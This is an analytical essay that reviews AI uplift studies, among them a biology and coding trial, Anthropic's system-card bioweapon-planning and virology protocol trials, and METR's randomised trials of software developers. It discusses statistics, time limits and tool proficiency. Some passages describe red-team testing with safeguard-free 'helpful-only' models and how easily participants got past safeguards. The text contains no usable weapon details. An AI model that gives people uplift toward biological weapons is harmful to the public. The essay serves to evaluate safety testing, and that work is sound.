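The answer format then magnifies small differences. On the molecular biology test, a correct answer meant identifying every true statement in a list of 4 to 10. If a list has seven statements and mistakes on them are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will get the whole question right about 48% of the time (0.90⁷), compared with about 25% for someone who is right 82% of the time. An 8-point gap on single statements would therefore be enough to produce nearly all of the 24-point gap in the table. The format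 may also have differed between people and models on other tests. According to the paper, the models took the non-coding tests in the harder multiple-response format, but it lists two of those tests, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, as single-choice.

### The test on which people beat the models

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored higher than the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin. The test had 18 questions, so the lead over the best model amounts to about one question. A few participants also found questions from the test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. If the models were tested in a different format, that would also have lowered their scores.

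The paper also reports that people with AI beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. A person who meets a refusal can switch to another model, which is a real advantage but has little to do with biology. The researchers accidentally left some of the instructions out of the participants' version, so they marked people and models on different criteria in the last part.

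### What a shorter limit would have found

Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. These interim answers provide rough estimates of U(s, h) at several values of h, which most uplift studies lack.

The AI arm's scores rose over time on most tests, including World Class Biology, the pathogen test and the DNA fragment task. The control arm's scores barely changed, and the paper names no test on which the AI arm's scores levelled off. Scale AI writes in its own summary that the AI arm's advantage often grew as participants spent longer on a task. On the tests where the AI arm kept improving, a 30-minute limit would have produced a smaller estimate of uplift and would not have shown that uplift was still growing.

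A shorter time limit would still have shown some effect. On the three tests that asked participants to select every true statement, the researchers counted the changes needed to correct each answer. The AI arm's answers needed fewer changes at every checkpoint, including the first. In the invented case, by contrast, learning the tool puts the AI arm behind for the first 30 hours. Asking a chatbot a written question takes little preparation, and some of these participants already knew the tools well.

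On Long-Form Virology, the AI arm's scores declined slightly over time. Each part posed a different problem and the order was fixed, so the decline does not show whether people's answers were getting worse. The arms did equally well on the first part. The control arm did better on the second, third and fifth parts, and the AI arm did better on the fourth. A study that stopped after three hours, when participants had completed the reading and the first part, would have found no difference between the arms.

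Interim guesses are an imperfect substitute for a trial with a shorter time limit. People who know they have six hours may spend the first half-hour reading, whereas people with half an hour would start answering at once, so the guesses at 30 minutes probably understate what a 30-minute study would find in both arms. Early stopping also makes the later averages harder to interpret. If they include only people still working, they reflect the most persistent people or the hardest questions. If they carry forward the last answers of people who stopped, the curves flatten partly because those people were no longer trying.

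Overconfidence may have led some participants to stop too soon, since people who feel certain have no reason to use their remaining time. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A determined attacker with the same false confidence might also stop early.

The flat scores in the control arm suggest that another hour or two of searching would not have closed the gap. They provide little evidence about what participants could do with weeks or months to study the subject properly. One control participant on a coding task watched a whole video course to understand a single algorithm, which is a poor use of a five-hour limit but would be a reasonable start for someone with a year.

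### Deference and checking

The researchers used a language model to label participants' notes. In the AI arm, 80.5% asked a model for a direct answer at least once and 83.1% checked a model's output at least once, so most did both. About half (51.9%) expressed doubt about which model to believe. These percentages fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so they probably count some people more than once. The labels are also noisy, since the labelling model recorded chatbot refusals for 22% of the control arm, which had no chatbot.

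Zhang and colleagues report that people who deferred more to the models did better. Simple arithmetic predicts this when a model is far more accurate than its user. Suppose the model is right 49% of the time and the user's own answers are right 5% of the time. A user who accepts 46% of the model's answers at random, and replaces the rest with their own, scores about 25%, which is what the novices scored on the molecular biology test. Accepting every answer would nearly double that score. The match doesn't prove that the novices lost points by rejecting correct answers, since using a weaker model could produce the same score. Easy questions may also explain part of the link between deferring and doing better, because people are more likely both to defer and to be right when the models give clear answers that agree.

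Deferring to the model is the best policy only for someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones. A skilled user would keep the correct answers and challenge the others, and so could score higher than the model alone. The model-alone score is therefore a minimum for such a user, and a study would miss some of the possible uplift even if its participants deferred perfectly.

Participants' views may be a poor guide to what training should teach. They most often said the most useful help was conceptual explanations (35%) or finding information (25%), and only 12% chose error detection. The researchers' analysis suggests that help with correcting errors mattered more. They estimated that AI access raised the share of responses in which people corrected a major mistake by 37 percentage points, although the interval runs from 6 to 67.

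### Several models at once

Participants in the AI arm could switch between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in one tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of the messages. Participants could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report, but they did so on only 37.5% of tasks. The researchers had limited it to one request an hour and advised people to use it sparingly, so a lack of skill does not fully explain the low use.

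Access to several models lets people compare answers. In one case, two models disagreed about a virology question, and the participant noticed the contradiction and looked for outside evidence. Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose that two models are each right 60% of the time, and that there are five equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, 92% of the answers on which they agree are correct. If they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, only 69% are. Models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere in between. When the models disagree, the user needs some knowledge or a good way of checking to choose between them.

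The study cannot show how much the extra models added, because no group had just one model. In the trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, by contrast, ten people had only Beam and ten had only Kimi K3, under aliases that hid which was which. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs that kind of comparison, because attackers can already use the others. Zhang and colleagues' design is better for a government that wants to know how much the tools on the market add in total.

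### Effort, safeguards and the top half

The programmers earned $50 an hour, and the people answering written questions earned $28. Most of the second group were staff who worked in person and got no bonus for correct answers. The researchers mention this arrangement as a reason to trust that people in the control arm did not secretly use AI. The lack of a bonus also gave participants little reason to improve a plausible answer. Low effort could lower scores in both arms, but it may explain part of the gap between participants with AI and the models alone, since using a model well takes patience. A motivated attacker with the same skill might have closed some of that gap.

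About 90% of participants in the AI arm gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, which the researchers take as evidence that current safeguards hardly slow people down. This finding also needs adjustment, because the participants included professional red teamers and the instructions for the notes did not ask about safeguards directly. Ordinary novices might have struggled more.

Zhang and colleagues also chart the average for the top half of performers in each group but give no figures for it in the text. The top half of the AI arm is a poor stand-in for skilled users because researchers can identify it only after marking the answers, so it includes lucky people as well as skilled ones. If seven of nine people succeeded at the DNA fragment task, everyone in the top half would have succeeded, even if all nine were equally skilled. Measuring tool proficiency beforehand would avoid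 this problem. The study included people with and without experience of prompting and model evaluation, but it does not report their scores separately.

### Comparing the result with Active Site's

This study found a large effect on tasks done on a computer, whereas Active Site found little effect in the laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work.

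The physical side of laboratory work is probably part of the explanation. If it were the whole difference, though, AI should also have helped Active Site's participants with the design step in their cloning task, but the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. That step is broadly similar to the DNA fragment task, and participants in both studies used models from the same period. On the DNA fragment task, the programmers with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 77.8%, far above their control arm.

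The tasks were not identical, and 15 people are too few to settle the question. The participants also differed in ways that could change the effect. The programmers could run code to check a design, and some had experience prompting or evaluating models. Active Site's participants, most of them undergraduates, had to fit the design work around weeks of other tasks. Giving both groups the same design problem, models and hours would show how much of the difference comes from the participants.

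## Anthropic's pre-release trials with novices and PhD biologists

Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks, and some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study worked for two months. AI developers usually want results before they release a model, so their trials are much shorter. Anthropic describes a series of such trials in the system cards it publishes with each major Claude model. In the first trials, people had up to two days to draft an attack plan. Later trials gave PhD biologists 16 hours, and in 2026 Anthropic started pairing biologists with specialists in using language models. In several trials, a model roughly doubled people's scores, but changes in participants, time limits and grading make it hard to tell how much uplift grew from one model to the next.

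### The planning trials and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic required stricter safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It ran a planning trial to test Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

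Anthropic hired the participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, two companies that supply contractors to AI developers. Such contractors may have used language models more than most people with the same education. The Future of Life Institute's entry does not describe the participants' scientific training, their experience with AI or any onboarding they received.

The trial was one of several tests that informed Anthropic's decision on safeguards. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter package of safeguards (*System card*, 2025). Anthropic's chief scientist said the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic, according to a report in TIME (Perrigo, 2025).

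Most of Anthropic's tests at the time were "rule-out" evaluations. A low score is evidence that a model is below a threshold, while a high score means only that the test can't rule out that the model has reached it. Low tool proficiency and short time limits are the greatest problem in this kind of test, because they can produce a falsely low score and lead a company to apply weaker safeguards than it should. They matter less to the Opus 4 decision, because if they reduced the measured uplift, the true uplift was higher and the case for strict safeguards was stronger.

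As with Active Site's results, a few people could have benefited far more than the rest without this being visible in the average. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called lebovic describes taking part in Anthropic's internal test of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which one non-expert got "huge uplift". The comment is unverified, and that person might have done well without AI.

Later cards concentrate on people with PhDs. Anthropic has conservatively treated several newer models as having reached the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, and has applied the safeguards. Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Opus 5 that, with those safeguards in place, determining exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less consequential". That is reasonable for the company's own decision, but the later cards therefore provide little new evidence about novices.

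### The 1.97-fold gain with Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's next threshold concerned more capable groups, such as moderately resourced state programmes. To test for it, the company asked PhD-level biologists to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which included 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure.

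| Model | People with the model | Time allowed | Average score (0 to 1) | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | Not given | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 16 hours over 4 days | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 hours over 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 hours over 3 days | Not given in the text | 4.3 |

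In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as an internet-only control group. The average with the model was 0.668, so the control average must have been about 0.34. The ratio for Opus 4 was 1.82, which implies a control average of about 0.27. The ratio was only 8% higher for Opus 4.5, but the difference between the two groups' averages was nearly 50% larger, at 0.33 compared with 0.22.

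The control group had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic attributes the later group's higher average to the extra time, and calculates each ratio from that trial's own control group. This is the right comparison, but the ratio still depends on the time limit. If the two extra days raised the average in both arms by 0.065, the whole gap between the control groups, then with only two days Opus 4.5 users would have scored 0.603 and their control group 0.274, a ratio of 2.2.

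That would have changed how the result compared with Anthropic's own standard, registered in advance, that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal of increasing capability. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, and it would have exceeded 2 if the control average had been 0.005 lower. The extra time could also have raised the ratio. If it added more than about 0.13 to the AI arm's average, a two-day trial would have found a ratio below 1.97.

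Chance matters at least as much with groups this small. According to the Mythos Preview card, the Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without it. If, for illustration, scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. The trial is fairly good evidence that the model helped these biologists write protocols, but it cannot show whether the model helped them more than Opus 4 would have.

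### Why a newer model scored lower

People using Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than those who had used its predecessor and made one more critical failure on average. Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.6 card that the Opus 4.6 groups had three days instead of four. According to the Mythos Preview card, both trials allowed 16 hours of work, which averages about 5 hours and 20 minutes a day over three days and 4 hours a day over four. An extra day can still give people time to rest, think or read outside the official hours. With about ten people per group, the difference in results could also be due to chance.

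A decline in the model's ability is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had improved in biology knowledge and tool use. The same card lists the Opus 4.5 average as 0.61 instead of the original 0.668, without explanation. This change is more than half the size of the remaining gap between the two models, so grading may also have contributed to the apparent trend.

The Opus 4.6 card also describes a creative biology trial of 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel laboratory workflows. Those with a model used it through the ordinary Claude.ai website, with web search and extended thinking. They scored about twice as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.5 and those using Opus 4.6, but the trial was so small that it would probably have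 detected only a large difference.

### Mythos Preview with and without a human user

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In its trial of the model, the company compared 12 people using Mythos Preview with 10 using Opus 4.6 and 6 using only the internet. It also had Mythos Preview attempt the task alone five times, with a scaffold and additional tools. In total, 28 people took part. The figure of 33 participants that is sometimes cited includes the model's five solo attempts.

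Anthropic reports that people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives the control group's average as 11.6. Mean scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it have also been reported, but Anthropic's text gives neither. Another unofficial summary, *Section 2*, gives the control score as 0.27, so the size of the gain in scores is uncertain.

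Anthropic may have recruited the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview users separately. The average it reports for Opus 4.6, 6.6 critical failures, is the same as the one it published two months earlier, so it probably reused the earlier group's results. If so, the Mythos Preview users may have differed from that group in ability or experience with AI, and randomisation could not have balanced those differences.

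Anthropic had the model write five protocols alone to see whether a scaffold and more tools would close "elicitation or tool-use gaps" it had seen in trials with people. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those of the people using the model, and all five ranked at or above the middle of the human group. On average, the biologists did not improve on what the model could do with a good scaffold. However, the best human protocol had two critical failures and the best model-only protocol had three, so at least one person may have improved on the model's work.

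Mythos Preview's result would have met a standard that Anthropic had used until a few months earlier. In the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic would have counted an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. With Opus 4.6, it lowered that limit to 1.8 after consulting experts. There is a good argument for the stricter limit. If each of the 18 possible failures had an independent 25% chance of occurring, the average would be 4.5 and only 0.6% of protocols would avoid all of them. At 10%, the average would be 1.8 and about 15% would avoid them all. But an attacker with more than 16 hours would not have to treat a written draft as final, and could ask other people to check it, test parts of it and correct the mistakes.

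Anthropic also gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological attack. The card describes no control group. Expert graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. An experienced user of language models might have asked the model to criticize an idea before developing it, although the model might still have missed the flaw.

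### Teams with an AI specialist

In 2026 Anthropic began to build tool proficiency into its trial design. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a new attack-planning trial with five teams of three. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and an "LLM power-user". RAND's early study had used teams with a similar mix. Anthropic's teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

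Those ratings are participants' opinions of how much the model helped, not measured gains. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most on subjects the user knew least about. One of them warned Anthropic that people may get this impression because they cannot recognise mistakes outside their own field.

A separate chemistry trial did have a control group. Seven PhD chemists worked alone with Mythos 5 and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a control group of three gives a very uncertain estimate of what chemists can do without the model.

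Anthropic also paired six PhD biologists with "dedicated LLM experts" and gave each pair 16 hours for an exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

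That conclusion is plausible, but six teams are too few to establish it. Generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and could still do so with some luck if it made a moderate difference. All six teams also had both the model and an AI specialist, so the exercise cannot show how much each contributed. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team tried to do it without AI.

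When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the order changed, and the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The best generalist team still beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalists could largely overcome the gap but that specialists kept a modest advantage because they spotted technical problems the model missed. The two rounds are more consistent with a small advantage for specialists than with none, but they involved only 11 teams.

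In other testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not tended to carry them forward. The difference could reflect knowledge of biology, practice with language models or both. The company's science fellows, who tested a model for the first time in this round, found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

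Anthropic similarly writes in the Mythos 5 card that getting the best scientific performance from a model still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often repeated attempts. Its tests did not isolate the effect of each, but the observation supports the change of method, because a biologist who works alone and rarely uses AI is a poor proxy for an organised group that can recruit an AI specialist.

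### How release schedules limit measured uplift

Luca Righetti argues in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. Anthropic, for example, published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026 and, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the Claude Opus 4.8 card on 28 May. An eight-week trial like Active Site's that started on 7 April would still have been running when the second card came out.

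Human trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic runs them on an earlier snapshot, a version saved before the model is finished. The results therefore don't reflect any improvements made after the snapshot. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests to check that the snapshot and the final model had similar capabilities. It did not directly compare the two for Mythos 5, but expected them to be broadly similar.

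Participants also have to use some of their time under the 16-hour cap to learn what a new model does well. Biologists who already use an earlier Claude model every day may need almost no time for this, but very few of the experts in OpenAI's 2024 study used language models daily.

Tools developed after a trial can greatly improve the same model's performance. On a programming task, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 made code run up to 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The company took this as a sign that current tools kept the model from using some of its ability. But a programming result cannot show how much a biologist would gain from better tools.

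Anthropic has also skipped trials for reasons other than short schedules. It ran no human tests of Claude Opus 5 because it judged the model less capable in this area than Mythos 5, which it had already tested with people. Anthropic now says it may omit uplift trials for any model that does not advance the frontier. Skipping trials saves effort when the judgement is correct, but automated tests cannot show whether a new model is easier for unskilled people to use.

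### Conditions that raise the measured effect

These trials probably show more uplift than most users would get, because participants had search and research tools and generally used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary users face refusals, classifiers that block dangerous topics and possible account suspension. The results are therefore more relevant to someone who has stolen the model or got past its safeguards than to a typical user. However, even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or gave weaker answers to dangerous questions.

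Pairing each biologist with an AI specialist could raise results further. This would help estimate what a well-organised group could do, but it would exaggerate how much AI helps a lone attacker with little AI experience. A PhD biologist can also correct the AI's errors where a novice would follow them. That raises the final score, but not necessarily the uplift, because the biologist would also do better without AI.

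Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give a rough idea of how the choice of participants can affect a result. For Opus 4.5, it mainly surveyed employees who were among the heaviest users of its coding tool, and they reported an average productivity gain of 220%. For Opus 4.6, it included more ordinary users, and the average fell to 152% even though the model was newer. The median was 100% both times, so a few enthusiasts may account for most of the difference. The figures are also personal estimates, from 18 people in the first survey and 16 in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that heavy users may give a distorted picture, while people without much experience may not know what the model can do.

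### What the cards leave out

The accounts of the virology trials do not describe any onboarding, participants' previous use of AI or how researchers assigned people to groups. They give the time limit but not how many hours participants worked. The newer cards mention "LLM experts" and "power-users" without defining either term. The reports of the biology exercises also lack usage records showing whether the specialists wrote the prompts, checked the answers or only gave advice.

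Without this information, readers cannot adjust the results to match a particular attacker. They would need to know the gain at each skill level, and groups of 10 or 12 are too small to give a reliable estimate of it.

The phrase "up to 16 hours" causes a similar problem because it gives the time limit but not how long participants actually worked. If they stopped after 10 hours because they were satisfied, a longer limit might not change the scores much, although better pay or stronger motivation might. If most were still correcting errors at the end, a longer limit could increase the scores considerably.

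Few recent trials by other developers are available for comparison. The Future of Life Institute listed none for the six other companies it assessed in July 2025, although OpenAI and Meta had published trials of earlier models. OpenAI's 2024 report gave more detail about participants than Anthropic's cards, including the training they received, how often they used language models and how long they took. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to expand its tests with people and arrange independent risk assessments. Larger groups would make the estimates more precise, but readers would still need to know participants' skills and working hours to apply those estimates to other people.

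## METR's trials of software developers and their experience with AI tools

Anthropic's system cards give few details about how much practice participants had with AI. METR recorded this in a randomised trial of software developers, so readers can compare its results by hours of experience with one tool. AI slowed experienced developers down in that trial, and critics argued that the developers were still learning to use it. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, a growing number of developers did not want to work without AI, which affected who took part and which tasks they submitted.

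### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task.

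Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at an average of two hours each. Each developer worked under both conditions and so served as their own comparison. Developers listed their tasks before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each one, which kept them from choosing easier work for one condition.

On the AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can search, edit and run code, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Onboarding was a 30-minute call that also covered data collection and questions about the study. METR considered developers trained once they could get Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, accept the changes and undo them. The call did not confirm that they could tell when the editor was worth using. Staff later reviewed screen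 recordings and emailed occasional tips, such as a reminder to point the agent to the relevant files.

The researchers measured the percentage change in completion time,

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1,

so a positive number means that AI slowed people down. They found an increase of 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and its developer thought it had taken about 80% as long as it otherwise would have. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

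Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. The researchers listed below-average skill with AI tools among ten factors whose effect was unclear.

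### Results by hours of experience

Nearly all the developers (93%) had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most had spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models. Only seven of the 16 had used Cursor before, and AI slowed them about as much as the others. Earlier use of web chatbots or of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, made no clear difference to the slowdown either.

If a lack of basic skills had held developers back, they should have improved during the study. The researchers therefore excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks, and found a similar slowdown. This check is limited because the average developer completed only eight or nine such tasks. By the paper's counts, excluding the first eight leaves only 29 of the 136 tasks, from nine developers.

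The researchers also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor at the time, including hours during the study. They saw no large differences in AI's effect across the first 50 hours. Only one developer passed 50 hours, and AI appeared to speed them up by roughly 25%. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this person down, and including their tasks moves the estimate for the most experienced group from a speed-up of about 25% to about zero. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about highly practised users, because it included only two and their results point in opposite directions.

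The trial was also too short for developers new to Cursor to gain 50 hours of experience with it. The 246 tasks add up to about 490 hours of work, or 31 hours per developer, and developers could not use AI on nearly half of the tasks. Someone who had never used Cursor would have finished with perhaps 20 hours of practice. All of the trial's findings about people with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience therefore depend on developers who had used it before the trial.

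### The dispute over learning costs

The programmer Simon Willison suggested that AI-assisted programming has a "much steeper learning curve than most people expect". On this view, METR measured the time developers lost while learning to use an unfamiliar tool in their normal work. Willison pointed out that 56% of participants had never used Cursor, and that one of the best performers with AI was also among the most experienced with the editor. The second point became much weaker when the other experienced developer came forward.

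Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied that inexperience does not explain why METR's result was different, because some earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers with similar or less experience. This is a good objection to inexperience as the whole explanation, but some of those studies used much simpler tasks. In one that found a 56% speed-up, developers wrote a very basic web server from scratch. A beginner may prompt well enough to produce a small new program and still struggle to get useful changes to a million lines of existing code.

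Rush also argued that most participants already knew how to prompt a model, and that people generally considered Cursor easy to learn for anyone used to VSCode, the editor it is based on. The expert forecasters still expected large gains after being told how much experience the developers had. It would therefore have been surprising if the tools took a lot of effort to learn, but Willison's claim was precisely that people underestimate that effort.

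The results by hours of use are a better test of whether learning the tool slowed METR's developers down. They showed no clear improvement in their first 50 hours with it, so a short learning period is an unlikely explanation. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire and said the study did not really address them. Willison agreed that it was a mistake to jump to a single cause, and found the developers' deep knowledge of their own code the most striking one.

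There is some evidence that AI could help these developers less than it would help a newcomer to the project because they were experts who could already do most of the work quickly. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew well. One developer, who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

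### Knowing when not to use the tool

Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who could predict when it would slow them down should have lost very little time. A 19% slowdown suggests that many misjudged this. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism separately from skill with AI tools, but knowing when not to use a tool is part of being skilled with it. Some developers may have accepted slower work because it felt easier and METR paid them by the hour. But most don't seem to have done so knowingly, since they thought AI had made them faster.

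More practice may not correct a developer's mistaken belief that AI saves time. Developers who finish a task with AI never find out how long it would have taken without it, so they have no obvious way to learn that the tool slowed them down. The participants did have some sense of which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings, which were cuts of a third or more in completion time. Timing similar tasks with and without AI might teach this judgement faster than another 50 hours of ordinary use, and an onboarding session that covers only prompting does not teach it.

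### Why the effect of practice is hard to measure

METR randomised whether developers could use AI on each task, so comparing the same developer's tasks with and without AI is a real experiment. It didn't randomise how much practice developers had with AI tools, so differences between experienced and inexperienced developers may have other causes. Developers who find that Cursor wastes their time will tend to stop using it, while those whose projects suit it will carry on. More experienced users would then show larger gains even if practice didn't improve anyone's skill.

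A trial of the effect of practice would recruit developers new to a tool, give a random half of them 100 hours with it, and then measure how much AI helps each half. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the practice alone would cost $15,000 per developer. The tool might also change substantially before the study ended, making some of the practice obsolete.

Even that design would not settle which baseline to use. Rush noted that long experience with AI might make developers worse at working without it, which would raise the measured speed-up even if the AI were no better. Suppose a developer needs 119 minutes for a task with AI and 100 without it. After a year of daily AI use, the same kind of task takes 100 minutes with AI and, because the developer is out of practice, 125 without it. A trial would now find that AI cuts completion time by 20%, even though the developer with AI is only as fast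 as they were without it a year earlier.

The 20% figure is right for an employer who wants to know what would happen if the AI disappeared tomorrow, but it does not measure how much better off the developer is than if they had never had AI. Skill with the tool changes both terms of U(s, h), defined earlier, which are performance with AI and performance without it. Studies that report only the difference between them cannot show which has changed.

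### The follow-up with newer tools

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR still randomised by task but lowered pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The table shows METR's (2026) estimates for both trials.

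| Developers | Number | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers had several more months to practise, and the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speed-up. Over the same months, developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task with little supervision, and the models behind them improved. METR did not hold the tool constant while skill increased, so nobody can say how much of the change came from practice and how much from better tools. The ten developers who came back may also differ from the six who didn't, and both of the later intervals include zero.

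Agents also made task times harder to measure, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. For example, an agent might run for 50 minutes on a task that would take 30 minutes by hand, and the developer might spend another 10 minutes writing the prompt and checking the result. AI would appear to cut the time by two thirds if the developer reported 10 minutes, but to double it if they reported the full hour. This problem is worst for people who run several agents at once, who are likely to be among the most practised users.

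METR thinks, partly based on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

### How reliance on AI changed the sample

An increasing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose. One developer from the original trial was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. The lower pay probably made refusals more common, although METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Becker and colleagues had raised the possibility of such refusals in 2025, but nobody they recruited had mentioned it at the time. After the first trial, one participant said they would be unlikely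 to join another because they would not want to work without AI.

Among developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Such tasks, on which AI cuts the time needed by 90%, would raise the average time saved considerably, but they were never randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

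A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if proficient developers decline to take part or leave out the tasks where AI helps them most. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI cuts completion time by 40% for 50 proficient developers and by 5% for 50 others, an average saving of 22.5%. If 30 of the proficient developers refuse to take part, the average among those left is 15%. Suppose also that the proficient developers' 40% saving consists of 60% on half their tasks and 20% on the rest, and that those who remain submit only tasks with the 20% saving. The trial then finds a saving of about 9%, less than half the true average, even though nobody's skill has changed and the randomisation has worked perfectly.

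Proficiency can therefore affect a study's result in two ways, by changing how much a participant gains from AI and by changing the chance that the participant, or their most suitable task, is in the study. In the earlier notation, p(s), the share of participants with skill s, falls at the skill levels where the gain from AI, U(s, h), may be highest.

Developers who refused to work without AI were not necessarily skilled at using it. The first trial showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them, so some of those who declined to take part may have gained little from it. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but this assumes that developers' expectations are at least roughly related to their real gains. The first trial gives some support for this assumption, since the slowdown was smaller on tasks where developers expected more help.

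Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. This is a more serious problem than a missing volunteer because dropping tasks after random assignment makes the two conditions less comparable. Tasks that developers never submit only change which work the estimate describes. If developers mainly dropped hard tasks, those they completed without AI would be easier on average, and AI would look less helpful than it was.

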